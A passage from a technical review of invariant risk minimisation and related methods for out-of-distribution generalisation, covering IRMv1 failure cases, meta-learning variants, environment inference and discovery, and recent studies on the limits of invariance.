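where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. For $d = 500$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$, this is about one example in six million. The gradient penalty shrinks with the square of the fraction. In a test environment far from the training ones, almost every example lies outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlations reverse strongly enough, it gets more than 97% of the examples wrong, apart from a small correction.

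This argument proves that the penalised objective has a bad solution with a near-optimal score, but not that gradient descent finds it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where each one lies.

Meta-learning offers at most a partial solution. Xu and Jaakkola's transfer risk can detect such a predictor in theory, but only from the rare examples outside the balls, and a training set of ordinary size may contain none. Without such examples, any learner has to rely on its own bias towards simple or smooth functions.

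### When the constraint selects the wrong predictor

Other failures don't require high-dimensional features. In Kamath and colleagues' two-bit problem where shape is the stronger feature, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and colour disagrees with it 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The table shows each method's predictions when shape indicates label 1, and the losses when colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time at test time.

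| | Colour agrees with shape | Colour disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a scalar head | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 approaches the last row as its penalty weight grows. To see why that row satisfies the scalar constraint, write $a$ for the prediction when colour agrees and $b$ for the prediction when it disagrees. If colour is wrong with probability $q$, the derivative with respect to the scalar head is zero when

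$$a(0.9 - q) + b(q - 0.1) = a^2(0.9 - 0.8q) + b^2(0.1 + 0.8q)$$

Both sides are linear in $q$, so an equation that holds in two environments holds in all of them, and adding more environments of this kind eliminates no solutions. The four solutions are $(0, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.8)$, $(0.956, 0.294)$ and $(0.294, 0.956)$. The third has the lowest training loss.

The flaw is in IRMv1's scalar head. A head that can adjust each prediction separately would reveal that, when colour disagrees with shape, the best prediction is 0.385 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. Meta-learning with a full head could therefore detect this difference, but the plain sum of meta-losses would hardly penalise it. Compared with using shape alone, refitted heads that use both features lower the total loss by 0.050, and swapping those heads between environments adds only 0.004.

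Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on images with these proportions. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so the failure was milder than in theory. The failure became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately.

IRM with the full constraint can also choose an invariant predictor that does poorly in new environments. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$, in every environment. Both features are invariant, but IRM can use only one of them, because a predictor that combines them is not invariant. The loss is 0.47 with $X_1$ and $0.47 + 0.09\theta$ with $X_2$. Here $\theta$ varies across environments between −1/6 and 1/3, and controls how often $X_2$ is zero and so carries no information. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses $X_2$, and its loss in a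 new environment can rise to almost 0.50, which is the loss from always predicting zero.

Both predictors satisfy the constraint here, and the mistake comes from using training risk to choose between them. Using cross-environment losses alone would lead to the same choice, since the best head for each feature never changes. A penalty on the spread of losses could correct the mistake. With $\theta$ at −0.10 and −0.05 in training, $X_2$ has a total loss 0.0135 lower than $X_1$, but its two losses have a standard deviation of 0.00225, so Meta-IRM's auxiliary term would favour $X_1$ if its weight exceeded 6. Kamath and colleagues note that requiring the joint distribution of features and labels to be constant would also select $X_1$, but that this requirement cannot be met when the label frequencies differ.

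Sampling noise can make an exact invariance constraint reject a feature that is truly invariant. Suppose shape mispredicts the label 25% of the time in each of three environments, while colour mispredicts it 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. IRM then selects shape. Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling noise by changing each of these probabilities by at most half a percentage point. No single head was then optimal for shape in all three environments, and the scalar version of IRM returned the predictor that always outputs zero. With 7,500 examples, the standard error of shape's error rate is half a percentage point.

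IRMv1 with a moderate penalty weight tolerates sampling noise, so the weight should increase only as the data set grows. Meta-learning also tolerates this noise because it never requires exact agreement between environments, but for the same reason it tolerates small real differences between them.

### Few pairs and familiar shifts

Meta-IRM learns from one transfer for each ordered pair of training environments. Colored MNIST has two training environments and so only two such pairs, which means every iteration repeats the same two transfers. In Finn and colleagues' sine-wave experiment, each iteration could use a new task.

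With so few transfers, the outer loop can find parameters that suit only these two. For example, the sum of two environmental features transfers perfectly in both directions but fails in the test environment. Fresh batches from the same environments make the meta-losses less noisy but add no new transfer. Gradient dropout, which Bae and colleagues use against meta-overfitting, varies the trial step but also adds no new environment.

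To test directly how much overfitting to pairs of environments matters in practice, one could train meta-IRM on two, three, five and ten environments with the same total number of images, and compare the meta-losses on training pairs with those on pairs that include a new environment. If such overfitting is important, the gap between these losses should shrink as environments are added.

More pairs would still not help if they all resembled each other. On Colored MNIST, the rate at which colour matches the label changes by 10 percentage points in the held-out environment. In the test environment, it changes by 70 or 80 points and the correlation reverses. Mixing the training sets in new proportions only produces match rates between 80% and 90%.

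### Inferring environments from a biased model

Many data sets have no environment labels at all. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a way to recover them, called EIIL:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually with ERM.
2. Freeze it and divide the examples between two environments so as to make the IRMv1 penalty of the reference model as large as possible.
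3. Train a new model with IRM, or another method that needs environments, on this division.

If the reference model uses only colour, the most revealing split puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in another. Colour then predicts the label correctly for every image in the first environment and none in the second, while shape predicts it correctly 75% of the time in both. For the colour-only predictor fitted to the pooled data, the IRMv1 penalty is 0.015 in the original environments and 2.24 in the new ones.

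This division should also suit the meta-learning methods, because the gradients for colour now have opposite signs from the start of training, so gradient agreement would discourage the use of colour. Creager and colleagues did not test meta-learning. They used IRM for Colored MNIST and GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss, for the other two data sets in the table. These are Waterbirds, which has images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and CivilComments, which has online comments to classify as toxic or not.

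| | ERM | EIIL | Same method with known environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, reversed test | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

On Colored MNIST, training on the inferred environments worked slightly better than training on the original ones, but the 2.9-point lead is about the size of the reported variation. ERM with equal weight on the two inferred environments would be a useful control, because colour would then match the label exactly half the time and would be little help in predicting it.

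EIIL finds useful environments only if its reference model relies on the wrong feature. Creager and colleagues showed this by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST. Above 20% noise, ERM learns colour, and EIIL matches or beats IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL falls behind IRM but still beats ERM. Below 10%, ERM learns shape and does well, while EIIL fails because its second step separates the images whose shape is misleading from the rest, which makes shape appear unreliable across the new environments. A hand-coded reference model that used only colour worked at every noise level, but building one requires knowing that colour is the problem.

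On Waterbirds, reference models worked better when they were not fully trained. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because ERM learns easy background features first. They suggest choosing a reference model whose performance drops sharply on validation data with the expected kind of shift. This again requires some knowledge of the shift. Their CivilComments experiments used worst-group validation accuracy to tune every method.

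### Creating environments by changing the data

Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, call it a "fundamental paradox" that finding the spurious correlations requires good environments, while defining good environments requires knowing the correlations. They create environments by transforming the data, for instance by recolouring digits with a chosen flip probability, rather than by sorting existing examples. Training alternates between updating the model and updating a probability distribution over the transformations. An extra term keeps this distribution close to a fixed starting one.

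The table gives accuracy on the reversed Colored MNIST test set. The flip probability is the chance that colour contradicts the label.

| | Flip probability in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0.1 and 0.2 | 66.8% |
| Meta-IRM | 0.1 and 0.2 | 70.5% |
| IRM, better-chosen environments | 0.2 and 0.8 | 72.2% |
| Adaptive IRM | learned, about 0.35 on average | 72.3% |

Changing the environments improved plain IRM by 5.4 points, more than meta-IRM's 3.7-point lead in the original ones. But the new environments also make the task much easier. With flip probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, colour matches the label in half of the pooled data, so it doesn't help ERM either. With an average flip probability of 0.35, colour predicts the label correctly 65% of the time and shape 75%, so the best ERM predictor would also rely on shape when the two disagree. The table therefore does not show how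 much of the gain comes from IRM.

A similar doubt applies to Rotated MNIST, where adaptive IRM scored 94.2% in the worst case and IRM scored 65.8%. IRM trained on two angles, while the adaptive method learned to spread its training over all five, including the three that IRM did not train on.

Matymov and colleagues acknowledge that the user still has to specify the family of transformations. Someone who decides to recolour the digits has already guessed that colour may be spurious. For photographs from different hospitals, it is much harder to specify a transformation that changes every misleading feature but leaves the signs of disease unchanged.

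### When invariance is costly or insufficient

Even with suitable environments, an invariant predictor may not be the best one. Several studies from 2026 examine this problem.

Slavutsky and Blei consider environments that affect the label directly. In one of their simulations, the label is

$$y = c + \alpha e + \text{noise}$$

where $c$ is a causal feature and $e$ is a number that describes the environment. A second feature, $s$, has no effect on the label but is a noisy measurement of $\alpha e$. With all variances and $\alpha$ equal to 1, the lowest possible average excess loss in new environments is 0.144 for a predictor that uses both features and 0.203 for one that uses only $c$. Discarding $s$ because it is not a cause therefore loses information about the environment that helps to predict the label.

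The random-intercept model also had the highest accuracy on four molecular screening tasks, at 77.1% to 90.8%, compared with 65.3% to 86.2% for IRM. IRM beat ERM on three of the four. On two tasks, the random-intercept model's accuracy was identical across runs to three decimal places. Training may have been stable, but the same result would occur if the model always predicted the more common class.

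In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) argue for combining stable and unstable features in medical imaging. They prove that if the raw image contains information about the label beyond what the stable features provide, the best predictor for each environment has a lower loss than the best stable-only predictor. This result shows a limit of invariance, but it does not show that one fixed predictor can beat the stable features in every environment, since the best use of the image may differ between environments.

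MaskGen outlines organs, vessels or tumours in three-dimensional scans. It gives a network the image and features from a frozen model that responds little to changes of scanner. During training it randomly hides some of these inputs so the network cannot rely on the image alone. The table gives validation scores for overlap with the correct outline, where 100 is perfect.

| Data set and shift | Stable features only | Both, nothing hidden | Both, half hidden |
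|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS, CT to MRI | 64.4 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| BraTS, type of MRI sequence | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| TopCoW, CT to MRI of blood vessels | 51.7 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| HVSMR, severity of heart disease | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| PanDG, imaging phase | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
| Prostate, hospital site | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

Simply adding the image helped on three data sets and hurt on the other three. With half of the inputs hidden, combining the image with the stable features beat the stable features alone on five of the six, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Diaz and colleagues did not train the stable features with IRM, so the results measure the performance lost by using only these features, not the performance lost to IRM's constraint.

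A different objective shows that a well-organised representation is no guarantee either. Maximal coding rate reduction trains features so that each class is compact and the classes lie far apart. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, analysed it with two binary features. One always equals the label, and the other contradicts it with a probability $\delta$ that depends on the environment. The gap between the best possible objective and the objective for the unstable feature alone is

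$$\frac{1}{2} \log\!\Big(1 + \frac{a^2}{1 + a}\,\delta(1 - \delta)\Big)$$

where $a$ depends on the precision of the code. With $a = 4$ and $\delta = 0.001$ in training, the gap is only about 0.5% of the best value. If $\delta$ is 0.999 in the test, the resulting classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time.

By analogy with IRM, Zhou and colleagues then required the same coding operation to be optimal in every training environment. They prove that a representation based entirely on the unstable feature can satisfy this requirement and still fail. The result does not apply to IRM, which constrains the head that predicts the label. In this example, IRM would select the stable feature because it has zero error everywhere.

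Zhou and colleagues describe IRM as widely successful. In November 2026, Lopez-Paz published a more sceptical assessment, that the evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited". It draws on work by Rosenfeld and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues, and the DomainBed study, not on new experiments. "Against All Likelihood" adds that a class label carries only a few bits of information per example. Lopez-Paz also quotes the philosopher Federica Russo's remark that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments, and calls the lack of one a central obstacle to out-of-distribution generalisation.
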